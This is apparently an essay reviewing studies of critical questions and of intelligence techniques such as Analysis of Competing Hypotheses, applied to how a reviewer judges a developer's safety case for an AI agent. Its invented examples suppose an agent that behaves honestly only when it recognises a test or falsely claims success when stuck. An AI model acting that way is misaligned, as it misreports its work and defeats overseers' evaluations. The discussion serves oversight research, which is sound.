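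Researchers know less about quick, intuitive judgments of arguments, partly because these are hard to measure. *An exploratory test of an intuitive evaluation method of perceived argument strength* (Hornikx, Weerman and Hoeken, 2022) compared a new measure of such judgments with an ordinary rating scale. The ratings predicted whether people accepted a claim and reflected the differences in quality that the researchers had built into the arguments, but the intuitive measure was not valid.

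### Teaching people to ask the questions

In *Teaching critical questions about argumentation through the revising process*, Song and Ferretti (2013) taught college students to revise their own essays on controversial topics. One group learned to ask and answer the critical questions for arguments from consequences and from example. A second group learned to use argument schemes to justify their position, without the questions, and a third learned neither. The first group wrote better essays than the other two, with more counterarguments, alternative standpoints and rebuttals.

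Because the second group also knew the schemes, the improvement probably came from the questions and not just from knowing the schemes. But these students were improving their own essays, whereas an overseer has to judge someone else's argument and usually cannot repair it.

*Using Critical Questions to Evaluate Written and Oral Arguments* (Nussbaum, Dove and colleagues, 2018) compared three sections of an undergraduate seminar. All the students filled in a V-shaped diagram before and during class discussions of social issues such as drug legalisation. They wrote each side's arguments on a separate arm of the V, and at the bottom they wrote a paragraph that weighed the arguments and reached a conclusion. In two of the sections, the diagram also had a box of critical questions about arguments from consequences.

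Over time, the students with the box wrote more refutations related to the questions than the students without it. They also did so in an in-class essay that had no box, which suggests they had learned the questions and no longer needed the prompt. The effect did not carry over to a course paper on whistleblowing, although the students who had used the box mentioned moral principles more explicitly there.

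In this quasi-experiment, the researchers did not assign students to the conditions at random. There was also only one comparison section, so an unusually quiet class or a few strong students could account for some of the difference. The lack of an effect on the course paper is also discouraging for overseers, because someone who learns the questions on a training day and meets an unfamiliar safety argument a month later is probably in a situation more like that of the students writing the paper.

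Some students given critical questions still do not weigh the two sides of an argument. Rapanta's (2022) review, *Douglas Walton's Contributions in Education*, describes a 2011 study in which Nussbaum and Edwards gave students a table with critical questions in one part and a checklist for each side in the other. Some students weighed the two sides, refuted one or combined them, while others restated or amplified the side they already considered stronger. A reviewer who wanted to approve a release could likewise fill in a form by restating or amplifying the case for approval.

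Rapanta calls for more research comparing critical questions with other kinds of question in classroom discussions. An earlier dissertation, Wissinger's *Using Argumentative Discussions to Enhance the Written Arguments of Middle School Students* (2012), had made such a comparison. Wissinger randomly assigned 151 pupils to two conditions for three weeks. All the pupils read the same historical documents, discussed them in small groups and learned how to structure an essay. Pupils in one condition learned the schemes for expert opinion and consequences and used the critical questions in their discussions, while those in the other used ordinary comprehension questions. The figures below are averages for the 12 small groups in each condition after the teaching.

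| Outcome | Critical questions | Ordinary questions | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical thinking in essays | 8.84 | 7.35 | Yes |
| Knowledge of the historical topics | 9.85 | 9.20 | Yes |
| Reading comprehension | 8.68 | 8.57 | No |
| Overall writing quality | 16.56 | 16.20 | No |
| Essay length in words | 184 | 176 | No |

This study is better evidence than the seminar study because it used random assignment and the comparison pupils also had questions to discuss. The adults leading the discussions switched between conditions, so a good teacher could not give one condition an advantage throughout. Pupils earned credit for historical thinking by using evidence, recognising the authors' points of view, putting events in context and rebutting the other side. Among pupils who learned the critical questions, 39% acknowledged the opposing argument in their essays before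 the teaching and 87% after it.

Wissinger reports an effect of 1.29 standard deviations on historical thinking, which would be remarkably large for a classroom intervention. But he used the standard deviation of small-group averages, which vary much less than individual pupils' scores. The gap of about 1.5 points is roughly 0.6 of the standard deviation among individual pupils in the critical-question condition, which is still a good result.

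Wissinger also grouped the pupils by how much they knew about the topics beforehand. The critical questions helped low-knowledge and high-knowledge groups by about the same amount, but they did not make up for missing knowledge. Groups that knew little scored 7.84 with the critical questions, while groups that knew more scored 8.25 with ordinary ones. Critical questions would probably also help an overseer who lacks the background to test the central step of an argument, but they probably would not make up for that lack.

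Each of these trials taught the questions for only one or two schemes, so students did not have to choose among dozens. Some of the researchers now doubt that teaching many schemes would be practical. In *Bridging dialogic pedagogy and argumentation theory through critical questions*, Nussbaum, Dove and Putney (2023) call it unwieldy to teach students to recognise schemes and instead propose a more general list of questions, covering vague terms, false premises, conclusions that do not follow, and counterarguments. But the trials support teaching specific questions for a scheme chosen in advance, and a general list may work less well.

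### Finding errors in someone else's argument

In the trials so far, students mostly made their own arguments. Yi Song, who ran the revision study with Ferretti, later worked on a task closer to reviewing, in which pupils read a letter to a newspaper and explain what is wrong with its reasoning. In a 2017 study by Song and two colleagues, the letter argued against banning advertisements aimed at children, and 83% of the eighth graders failed to write a high-quality critique. Some did not notice the fallacies. Others noticed that something was wrong but could not explain it, or did not connect their criticism to any part of the letter.

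*Exploring the Effect of a Scaffolding Design on Students' Argument Critique Skills* (Song, Chao and Attali, 2020) reports an experiment on whether practice questions help students critique arguments. The researchers randomly assigned 472 seventh and eighth graders to three groups. One group went straight to the letter. Another first answered seven multiple-choice questions on the same topic, five about identifying reasoning errors in short arguments and two about wording a critique. The third group answered the same questions and also saw the correct answers. The study tests brief practice in spotting errors, since the students did not learn any argument schemes or critical questions.

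Raters scored each critique from 0 to 4. On the advertising letter, pupils who skipped the exercise averaged 1.38, and those who did it without feedback averaged 2.00, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Showing pupils the correct answers did not help further, perhaps because the answers came without explanations. On a second letter, which argued for paying pupils for good grades, the exercise made no real difference, with averages of 1.27 without it and 1.35 with it. The best average, 2.00, was only at the level the raters called "limited", where a pupil finds at least one major problem but may explain it badly.

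Song and colleagues suggest that the exercise suited the first letter better because both covered several kinds of error. The second letter's main error was inferring a cause from a correlation, so pupils had to think of other reasons why grades might have risen. Knowing the name of the error would not tell them what those reasons were. The same difficulty came up with the leaked benchmark. Many pupils also liked the idea of being paid for their grades, which may have kept them from looking for faults.

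Later in the same class period, every pupil critiqued the other letter without an exercise. Those who had done the exercise earlier did no better than those who had not. The exercise helped with one letter at most, which is a reason to put prompts next to each argument a reviewer has to judge instead of relying on a short lesson beforehand.

### Raising objections and judging correctly

An essay from Wissinger's trial shows why counting objections can mislead. The pupil had to weigh President Eisenhower's claim that national income was more fairly spread than ever before against a statement by a woman named Anna Blanck that workers spent almost their whole pay on food and rent. The pupil believed Blanck, reasoning that Eisenhower had not lived through what those workers had. Wissinger presents this as a good use of one of the schemes. The pupil did question a source, which none of these pupils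 had done before the teaching. But the pupil didn't ask the same question about Blanck, whose experience was of the workers she knew. A president with access to national statistics was in a better position to describe incomes across the country.

Another pupil in the trial came to doubt President Johnson's account of the Gulf of Tonkin incident, which he had used to justify attacking North Vietnam, and in this case the doubt was well founded. A researcher who counted challenges to sources would credit both pupils equally.

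This problem is clearest with questions about consequences. Almost any policy has some disadvantage, so a student who asks about disadvantages will nearly always find one to write down, whether the case for the policy is good or bad. More refutations could mean that students understand the arguments better, or just that they were asked to write something. Essay scores do not show which explanation is right either, since people who fully understand the arguments can still disagree about whether to legalise drugs.

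Every letter in Song's studies had known faults, so the studies could not measure false alarms. None of these classroom trials reports how often students accepted sound arguments and rejected unsound ones, so d', the measure of discrimination, cannot be calculated from their results. The trials give reasonable evidence that critical questions help students produce objections, but it is still unknown whether the questions help anyone judge arguments correctly.

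Counting objections could also underestimate how well readers judge arguments. The pupils who rated fallacies as less reasonable but could not say why would have scored badly on a written critique. This matters less for an overseer, because she usually has to give reasons for rejecting a colleague's safety argument.

The Dutch experiments on accepting claims already have most of what a better trial would need. They include arguments that meet the criteria and arguments that violate them, and they record how far each reader accepts the claim. They lack a group of readers given critical questions and a comparison group that spends the same time on ordinary questions. Comparing the two groups would show whether critical questions help readers tell the two kinds of argument apart or only make them less willing to accept claims in general.

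Such a trial would also need a standard of soundness that does not depend on readers' reactions. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* describes how persuasion researchers often instead first test arguments on a group of people, then call an argument strong if it prompts mostly favourable thoughts and weak if mostly unfavourable. An argument with a subtle flaw that most people miss would count as strong under this method, and a reviewer who caught the flaw would be marked wrong.

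## How Analysis of Competing Hypotheses and related techniques work

Intelligence analysts have much the same problem as the safety reviewer. Their evidence is incomplete, they may never learn whether they were right, and some of the people they study are trying to deceive them. Agencies in the United States, Britain and elsewhere teach them structured analytic techniques.

### Why agencies adopted the techniques

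The techniques owe most to Richards Heuer, a CIA officer. His *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote between 1978 and 1986 to explain findings from cognitive psychology to his colleagues. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he writes that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right, check whether the available information supports it, and stop if it does. Decision analysts call this satisficing, or settling for the first answer that seems good enough. But most of the supporting information may fit other answers just as well.

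American analysts faced this problem in 1973. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) reproduces extracts from agency reports from the days before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October. On 3 October, the CIA passed on a Syrian officer's explanation that his army was massing at the front because it feared an Israeli attack. In a joint report the next day, the agencies judged a major war unlikely. But Syria would have moved troops to the front whether it feared an attack or was planning one, so the movements did little to show which explanation was right.

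The techniques remained largely optional for another thirty years. That changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which followed a mistaken judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The inquiries into the 2001 attacks dealt mainly with relations between the CIA and the FBI, but RAND, a research organisation that interviewed analysts for the government, considered analysis central too. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) notes that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is a popular explanation of the Iraq error. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 required American agencies to use the techniques, under the name "alternative analysis".

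Besides reducing bias, the techniques are meant to improve teamwork and document the reasoning behind a judgment, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. A written record could be useful even if the judgment is no better, because a colleague who disagrees can point to the exact item in dispute.

### The steps of ACH

ACH has eight steps. In this invented example, the safety reviewer applies them to the forty-page argument that a new agent is safe to release.

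The reviewer begins by listing the possible hypotheses. Heuer recommends doing this in a group of people with different backgrounds, because individuals are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. He also warns that more than seven hypotheses may be unmanageable. The reviewer and her colleagues settle on three. The agent may be generally honest, it may be honest only when it recognises a test, or it may claim success whenever it gets stuck.

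At this stage, analysts should not drop a hypothesis just because nothing supports it. Heuer distinguishes unproven hypotheses, which have no evidence for them, from disproved ones, which have evidence against them. Hypotheses that involve deception are often unproven, because a competent deceiver leaves few signs. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, American agencies had reported no indication that it would do so soon. Heuer's chapter argues that they should have considered whether India was planning a test and hiding the preparations. Before writing "there is no evidence that", an analyst should ask whether evidence would be expected if the hypothesis were true. The same question applies to a safety report in which developers say they found no evidence that their agent behaves differently in tests.

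The reviewer then lists the evidence, which can include assumptions and expected events that did not happen. She puts the hypotheses across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, then goes row by row, rating each item against every hypothesis. The last row comes from a pilot in which staff used the agent for real work.

| Evidence | Generally honest | Honest only in tests | Claims success when stuck |
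|---|---|---|---|
| The agent passed 28 of 30 honesty tests | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Both failures came in the tests that looked most like ordinary work | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| The reasoning it writes out before acting never mentions being tested | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| In the pilot, it admitted failure in all 15 tasks it could not finish | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

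The reviewer works along the rows to see how diagnostic each item is, meaning how far it helps to separate the hypotheses. Heuer compares undiagnostic evidence to a high temperature, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. The 28 passes are undiagnostic too, because an agent that recognised most of the tests would have passed them, and so would one that rarely got stuck. In the next step, the reviewer therefore moves that row to a separate list, although the developers spent most of their forty pages on it. She also reconsiders the wording of the hypotheses and adds any she has missed.

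Now she works down the columns and ranks the hypotheses by how little evidence there is against them. "Generally honest" has one inconsistent item and the other two hypotheses have two each, so she ranks general honesty as the most likely.

The sixth step is to test how much this ranking depends on a few items. The third row rests on the assumption that an agent that recognised a test would say so in its written reasoning. If it might not, the row no longer distinguishes between the hypotheses, and "generally honest" ties with "honest only in tests" at one inconsistent item each. The last row rests on the assumption that the agent believed the pilot was real work. If it may have thought the pilot was a test too, that row also stops counting against "honest only in tests", which then has no inconsistent items and ranks first. The case for release therefore depends on two assumptions that the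 developers may never have written down. The matrix in this example is tiny, but Heuer reports that analysts often find their judgments rest on far fewer items than they had thought.

Finally, she reports how likely she considers each hypothesis, including the less likely ones, and names future observations that would change her mind, such as a false claim of success in ordinary use. Writing these down in advance makes them harder to explain away later.

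ACH is laborious, since sixty items of evidence and five hypotheses would need 300 ratings. It also tends to make people less sure of their favourite answer. Heuer thinks this fairly reflects the uncertainty, and he may be right, but a reviewer who becomes more doubtful about every conclusion has only changed her rejection threshold. Heuer calls ACH a proven process, though trials have since given it little support.

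### How counting can go wrong

Dhami and colleagues point out that ACH lacks clear criteria for rating an item of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with a hypothesis, and that its way of combining the ratings can depart from Bayes' theorem. A small example shows how large the departure can be. Suppose hypotheses H1 and H2 are initially equally likely, and an analyst has three items of evidence that are independent of one another under each hypothesis. She marks an item as inconsistent with a hypothesis if its probability under that hypothesis is below 0.5.

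| Item | Probability if H1 is true | Probability if H2 is true | Inconsistent with | Likelihood ratio, H1 to H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.6 | H1 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | H1 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.02 | H2 | 30 |

H1 has two marks against it and H2 has one, so ACH favours H2. To apply Bayes' theorem, the analyst multiplies the probabilities in each column:

- H1: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096
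- H2: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.0072

Since the hypotheses started out equally likely, the probability of H1 is 0.096 / (0.096 + 0.0072), or about 93%.

The count goes wrong here because it gives each item one mark regardless of its strength. Items A and B are each one and a half times as likely under H2 as under H1, so together they favour H2 by a little over two to one. Item C favours H1 by thirty to one.

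The result also depends on the probability below which the analyst calls an item inconsistent. If she set this cut-off at 0.3, H1 would have no inconsistent items and ACH would favour it. No cut-off is right in general, because the strength of evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, not on how low either one is. An item with a probability of 0.4 under H1 and 0.02 under H2 would count against both hypotheses under the original rule, even though it favours H1 by twenty to one.

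Heuer himself calls the count "only a rough ranking", says that some evidence matters more than other evidence, and insists that the analyst, not the matrix, must make the decision. An analyst who followed this advice would probably notice that item C almost rules out H2. But she would then be relying on her own judgment, which the procedure was supposed to support.

### Supporting evidence and prior probabilities

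ACH ranks hypotheses by the evidence against them and ignores the evidence for them. Heuer reasons that no amount of consistent evidence can prove a hypothesis, because the same evidence may also fit its rivals, but one inconsistent item may be enough to reject it.

That asymmetry holds for universal claims, since one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. But analysts and safety reviewers mostly judge particular cases, where a single piece of evidence rarely rules anything out. A false statement doesn't prove that an agent is dishonest, for example, because an honest agent can make mistakes. When evidence only makes a hypothesis less probable, it makes at least one rival more probable, so there is no reason to count only the first effect. The analyst has already removed evidence that fits every hypothesis by deleting the rows that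 don't help distinguish between them.

Ignoring supporting evidence is harmless if every cell contains either "consistent" or "inconsistent", since the consistent items are then the remaining rows. It causes errors when some ratings are neutral or stronger than others. Suppose four independent items each have a probability of 0.9 under H1 and 0.5 under H2. None falls below the 0.5 line, so an analyst using ACH would find them consistent with both hypotheses and delete all four. But if the hypotheses started out equally likely, these items would raise the probability of H1 to about 91% by Bayes' theorem.

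The count also leaves out prior probabilities, meaning how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence came in. If H1 had started at 5% in the three-item example, the same evidence would raise it to only about 41%, and H2 would be more likely, even though the marks in the matrix would be the same. Dhami and colleagues therefore expect ACH to diverge from Bayes' theorem when the priors are far from equal. An analyst can include some of this information by entering background assumptions as rows of the matrix, but a base rate such as "one agent in twenty has this fault" then becomes just another mark.

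### What weighting repairs

Later versions of ACH rate each cell on a five-point scale, from highly inconsistent (−2) to highly consistent (+2), and add up only the negative scores. The table applies this rule and two others to items A, B and C. In each case, a lower score is better for the hypothesis.

| Scoring rule | Score for H1 | Score for H2 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point for each inconsistent item | 2 | 1 | H2 |
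| Two points if highly inconsistent, one if inconsistent | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| Sum of −ln(probability) over all items | 2.34 | 4.93 | H1 |

The five-point scale recovers some of the lost strength, but only enough for a tie, because it counts "highly inconsistent" as twice "inconsistent" however improbable the item is. The analyst could also weight item C more heavily for its importance. Tripling its weight would put H1 ahead, but she would have to choose that number herself, and a reviewer who wanted H2 to win could choose a smaller one.

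The last row uses probabilities, which Heuer allows as a refinement. For each cell, the analyst estimates how probable the item would be if the hypothesis were true. Adding the negative logarithms of these estimates is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the gap of 2.59 between the two scores corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1. Using probabilities fixes both the loss of strength and the neglect of supporting evidence. The analyst still has to include the prior odds, which makes the full calculation an application of Bayes' theorem.

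She will seldom know the probabilities precisely, but she can check how precise she needs to be. H1 stays ahead as long as item C has a probability below about 0.27 under H2. If she is sure that item C is "very unlikely" under H2, she doesn't need the exact figure to tell which hypothesis is ahead.

No choice of weights corrects for overlapping evidence. If the developers built ten honesty tests from one template, the reviewer may learn hardly more from ten passes than from one. Entering the passes as ten rows, or multiplying their probabilities as though they were independent, exaggerates their importance. She has to notice the common template and either merge the rows or estimate how probable each pass is given the earlier ones.

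### Key assumptions check

A key assumptions check is a review of what must be true for a judgment to hold. An individual or a team can do one in an hour or two, at the start of a project or on a finished draft. *Key Assumptions Check*, a guide based on a 2015 book by Beebe and Pherson, divides the work into four steps. A group that includes outsiders suggests assumptions, lists and criticises them on a whiteboard, sorts them into supported, uncertain and unsupported, and then refines the list.

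For the safety argument, the list might include the assumption that the company will release the same version of the agent that it tested, which the developers can confirm from their records. It might also include the assumption that the agent could not tell the pilot from a test, which is uncertain at best. The procedure would have been useful in 1973 too. On the day the war began, the CIA wrote in a bulletin that an attack made little sense for Egypt and would be suicidal for Syria. This reasoning assumed that neither leader would start a war he expected to lose on the battlefield. Outsiders might have called that assumption uncertain, though this is much easier to see in hindsight.

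The technique provides no rule for how far an unsupported assumption should lower confidence in the conclusion. Even a sound argument rests on some unchecked assumptions, so a long list of them isn't a reason to reject it. Heuer remarks that everyone agrees analysts should question their assumptions, and that the difficulty is knowing which ones. He sees the sensitivity test in ACH as an advantage because it identifies the assumptions that would change the ranking of hypotheses if they were wrong.

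### Devil's advocacy

In devil's advocacy, someone builds the best possible case against a widely held view. The name comes from an office that Pope Sixtus V created in the sixteenth century to collect arguments against making a candidate a saint. The advocate first sets out the prevailing judgment with its assumptions and evidence, then argues for the opposite conclusion using existing evidence, including any that others neglected, and new evidence. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* recommends the technique for critically important questions on which analysts strongly agree, especially if they have worked on the issue for a long time.

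After the 1973 war, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted consensus to be challenged automatically, and his staff spent most of 1974 studying how to do this. According to Marchio, some officials objected that the role of devil's advocate was artificial, because an advocate whom everyone knows to be acting drifts towards extreme positions. Others thought analysts should settle disagreements among themselves while drafting. One asked what anybody could do with the advocate's conclusion except tell policymakers to worry about it. The agencies never formally adopted the proposal, but some critics accepted the technique for cases where the minority view would have very serious consequences if correct. Releasing a possibly dangerous agent seems to be such a case.

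Another difficulty is that the advocate argues against the prevailing view whether or not it is right. Readers can still learn from how good the case is. If an able advocate finds only far-fetched objections, that is some reason to trust the conclusion, but readers have to judge which objections are far-fetched.

### How the techniques differ from critical questions

ACH compares rival conclusions against a whole body of evidence, while the critical questions for an argument scheme test one inference. The two methods sometimes lead to the same next step. In the earlier benchmark example, asking what else could explain the higher score led the reviewer to suspect that the new model had memorised leaked answers. In ACH, "memorised the answers" would have been a column next to "reasons better", and the score would have been consistent with both. With either method, she would have seen the need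 for fresh problems, provided that she thought of a leak.

ACH and the critical questions differ more in how they treat the computer security professor's claim that the agent could not have recognised its tests. In an ACH matrix, the claim is one row, inconsistent with the hypothesis that the agent is honest only in tests. A reviewer could fill in that row without asking whether the professor had read the tests, though the sensitivity test might later lead the reviewer to check. The critical questions for expert opinion would prompt the reviewer to check straight away. But the reviewer could get good answers to all six questions and still not know how much weight to give the professor's opinion relative to the evidence from the pilot.

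ACH works best when a question has a few rival answers and the evidence comes in separate pieces, which form the rows of its matrix. A long derivation does not divide into rows this way, because each step depends on the one before. If the ninth step contains a mistake, the reviewer has to examine that step to find it, and comparing the final conclusion with its rivals may not lead her there.

The sensitivity test is the most obvious place to combine the two methods. In the safety matrix, the ranking depended partly on the agent never mentioning tests in its written reasoning. The developers took this silence as a sign that the agent had not recognised the tests. This is an argument from sign, and its critical question would lead the reviewer to ask how often models that recognise a test say so.

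## What trials of structured analytic techniques have found

When the US Congress required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques in 2004, almost nobody had tested the best-known one, ACH. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, knew of only one experiment on whether it works. In that experiment, Folker (1999) found that ACH helped intelligence analysts reach the correct answer to one problem but not to another. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, still found little systematic evaluation of any of the techniques.

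The most informative evidence comes from three experiments that randomly assigned people to use ACH or to work without it. Cheikes and colleagues, including Lehner and Adelman, ran one and published it again in 2008. Another produced two papers on the same fifty British analysts. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, analysed the probabilities the analysts gave on a questionnaire, while Dhami and colleagues analysed their written working. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) reported the largest experiment in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*.

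| Experiment | Participants | Task | Preparation for the ACH group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheikes and colleagues | 24 employees of a research company, half with intelligence experience | Explain an explosion, using 60 items of evidence | A tutorial with two worked problems |
| Mandel and colleagues; Dhami and colleagues | 50 British intelligence analysts | Identify a captive's tribe, using 12 traits | A half-day course |
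| Karvetski and Mandel | 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online | Classify six graffiti suspects, using three items each | One slide, then instructions at each step |

### Confirmation bias and the order of evidence

The explosion happened in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa in 1989, and nobody has conclusively established its cause. Participants considered three explanations: a crewman rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction caused a spark, or the gun captain planted a device. They received the evidence in four rounds of 15 items and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round. The researchers chose the items so that ramming and sabotage looked better at first, but friction had the least evidence against it at the end, according to their own ratings. The ACH group rated each item in a matrix as they read it, while the others filled in the matrix only after reading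 everything.

If ACH frees people from their first impressions, its users should have given friction more points by the end. They did, going from 22.9 to 31.6, while the comparison group went from 30.2 to 28.5. With 12 people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance, and both groups still gave ramming the most points at the end.

To measure confirmation bias, Cheikes and colleagues correlated people's confidence in an explanation after one round with how favourably they rated the next round's evidence for it. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without it, again not a significant difference. Participants reversed the researchers' reading of which way an item pointed in only 14 of 984 ratings, but they gave more weight to evidence for the explanation they already preferred, for example by rating it +2 where similar evidence for a rival got +1. A colleague checking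 the finished matrix would have trouble spotting this, because these ratings have the right sign.

The result looks different when it is split by experience.

| Correlation between confidence and later ratings | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| People with intelligence experience | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |
| People without it | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |

ACH appears to have removed most of the bias in people new to analysis and none in people who had worked as analysts. But the 0.77 comes from five people, and the researchers had not recruited participants for this comparison. They also counted each person nine times in their significance test, once for each combination of round and explanation, as if these were separate people. The experiment does not establish that ACH helps beginners, but the possibility is worth testing again.

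An item of evidence can also count for more because it comes early or late, which psychologists call a serial position effect. Karvetski and Mandel cite a 2019 study in which Whitesmith tested ACH on an intelligence scenario and found that it reduced neither this effect nor confirmation bias. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter reporting a meta-analysis, finds no compelling evidence that either bias works differently in intelligence analysis than elsewhere, which is some reason to expect similar results when people review AI output. The chapter also concludes that the volume of information and the need to rely on memory probably affect how much order matters, so simply keeping the whole argument in view might help a reviewer.

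### How analysts used the matrix

The fifty British analysts had to work out which of four tribes a captive belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the local population. Analysts knew which of 12 traits the captive had and how common each trait was in each tribe. For instance, 90% of the Conda and 10% of the Acanda were under 40. If the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives a 46% chance that he was Conda, 31% Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda.

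Dhami and colleagues went through each analyst's notes. Some figures for the comparison group cover fewer than 25 people because some people's notes didn't show enough to judge.

| What the analyst did | ACH group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
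| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Scored the evidence consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched the working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Analysts who used ACH left out less evidence and were far more likely to check their assumptions than those who didn't. But they chose the right tribe no more often, and neither group did much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

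Ignoring population shares was especially damaging here. An analyst who did the rest of the Bayesian calculation correctly but treated the tribes as equally common would have put Acanda first, at about 36%, although it is the least likely of the four. ACH has no step for such base rates, and hardly anyone in the ACH group used them. A safety reviewer could make the same mistake by studying thirty test results closely without asking how often agents of this kind have the fault.

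Defenders of ACH could reply that half a day is too little training. Only five of the 25 analysts followed the rule of counting only inconsistent evidence, and most of the others added up evidence for and against. So the experiment tested ACH as analysts use it after a short course, and Dhami and colleagues agree that somebody should test it as designed. They also mention a 2007 report that army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instruction. An agency that adopts ACH will probably get the version its analysts are willing to use. Following the rule more strictly might not have helped much anyway, since it means ignoring useful evidence.

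### Whether analysts are as biased as ACH assumes

The notes also suggest that many analysts may not have the habit that agencies teach ACH to correct. Of the 20 untrained analysts whose method Dhami and colleagues could identify, 16 weighed evidence both for and against the tribes, and four relied on supporting evidence alone. Sixteen of the 25 untrained analysts drew a matrix without being asked. The battleship experiment raises a similar doubt, because people with intelligence experience showed a weaker link between their confidence and their later ratings than people without it (0.23 against 0.47).

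That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because no analyst had any reason to want the captive to be a Conda. Bias may be stronger when people have already committed to an answer. In a 1989 study that Cheikes and colleagues describe, pairs of army intelligence analysts estimated where an enemy would attack, then received three rounds of reports, each with equal evidence for the two most likely routes. Their confidence in their original choice was generally high and tended to rise, and they gave contradictory reports less weight or even dismissed some as deliberate deception. A developer reviewing her own team's safety argument is probably more like these analysts.

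### Accuracy and coherence

After the tribe exercise, every analyst gave a probability for each of the four tribes. Mandel and colleagues measured accuracy by the average gap between these probabilities and the Bayesian ones. The gap was 0.26 in the ACH group and 0.21 in the comparison group, while random answers would have produced 0.33. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 in favour of ACH to 0.11 against it. Mandel and colleagues write that ACH can undermine accuracy, which is possible, but the experiment is too small to show it. The interval does make a large benefit from ACH unlikely on this task.

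The researchers also found no sign that ACH gave analysts a real advantage in ranking the hypotheses. The correlation between each analyst's ranking of the tribes and the correct ranking averaged 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without it. This comparison addresses the reply that ACH is meant to rank hypotheses and not to put numbers on them.

ACH did clearly help analysts with one task, rating how useful each of the 12 traits was for identifying the tribe. These ratings correlated 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness in the ACH group, compared with 0.17 in the comparison group. But the ACH users who rated usefulness best were hardly more accurate about the tribes than other ACH users, while in the comparison group better raters did tend to be more accurate. Mandel and colleagues had not predicted this pattern and want to see it repeated. They suggest that going through the matrix row by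 row draws attention to the value of each item, but that ACH's scoring rule gives analysts no good way to combine the items into a judgment.

The four probabilities should also have added up to 100%, because the captive belonged to exactly one tribe. Their sum averaged 177% in the ACH group, or 44% per tribe, and 154% in the comparison group, or 39% per tribe. Neither group was much good at telling the tribes apart. The ACH group's higher probabilities resemble a shift in a reviewer's rejection threshold, although the difference between the groups could again be due to chance.

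When the analysts judged only whether the captive was from one of the two friendly tribes or one of the two hostile ones, their probabilities added up to roughly 100%. People tend to assign a higher total probability to a possibility when it is split into parts, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. For the same reason, a reviewer who lists four ways an agent could be dishonest and estimates the probability of each separately could overestimate the total.

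### Do the laboratory tasks resemble real analysis?

Unlike the fifty analysts tested, real analysts do not receive a complete list of hypotheses or exact percentages for every item of evidence. Both papers on the fifty analysts address this objection by arguing that real problems are harder, and that there is no reason to expect ACH to help with them if it does not help with an easy one.

The reply is only partly convincing. ACH begins by asking people to think of explanations they might have missed, but the tribe exercise gave participants all the explanations. The matrix is also meant to reduce how much people have to remember, which matters less with 12 traits on a page than with hundreds of reports. An American government handbook calls ACH highly effective when there is a lot of data to absorb, but Mandel and colleagues point out that the handbook cites no evidence for this. The closest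 test of that claim is the battleship experiment, which used 60 items and had mixed results at best.

Karvetski and Mandel answered another part of the objection by giving participants vague and unreliable evidence. Participants judged whether each graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. In one case, a background check described the suspect as "likely" a street artist. An informant of unknown reliability agreed, but a completely reliable one said he was a gang member. The suspects were invented, so no answer was correct. The researchers therefore asked participants beforehand what probability they attached to each phrase and reliability rating, and worked out what those probabilities implied about each suspect.

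Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75%, expects the unknown informant to be right 55% of the time, and expects the reliable one to be right 95% of the time. The odds that the suspect is a street artist start at 3 to 1. The unknown informant's report multiplies them by 0.55/0.45, which gives about 3.7 to 1, and the reliable informant's report multiplies them by 0.05/0.95, which leaves about 0.19 to 1. This person should be about 84% sure that the suspect is a gang member.

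In both groups, people's probabilities agreed with what their own assumptions implied about which hypothesis was more likely only around 65% of the time. Their probabilities were also much too cautious, averaging 13 percentage points from 50% after each pair was adjusted to add up to 100%, when their assumptions implied 33 points. ACH made no significant difference to either result. It also didn't make people more likely to pick the hypothesis they had just rated more probable, which they did about three quarters of the time.

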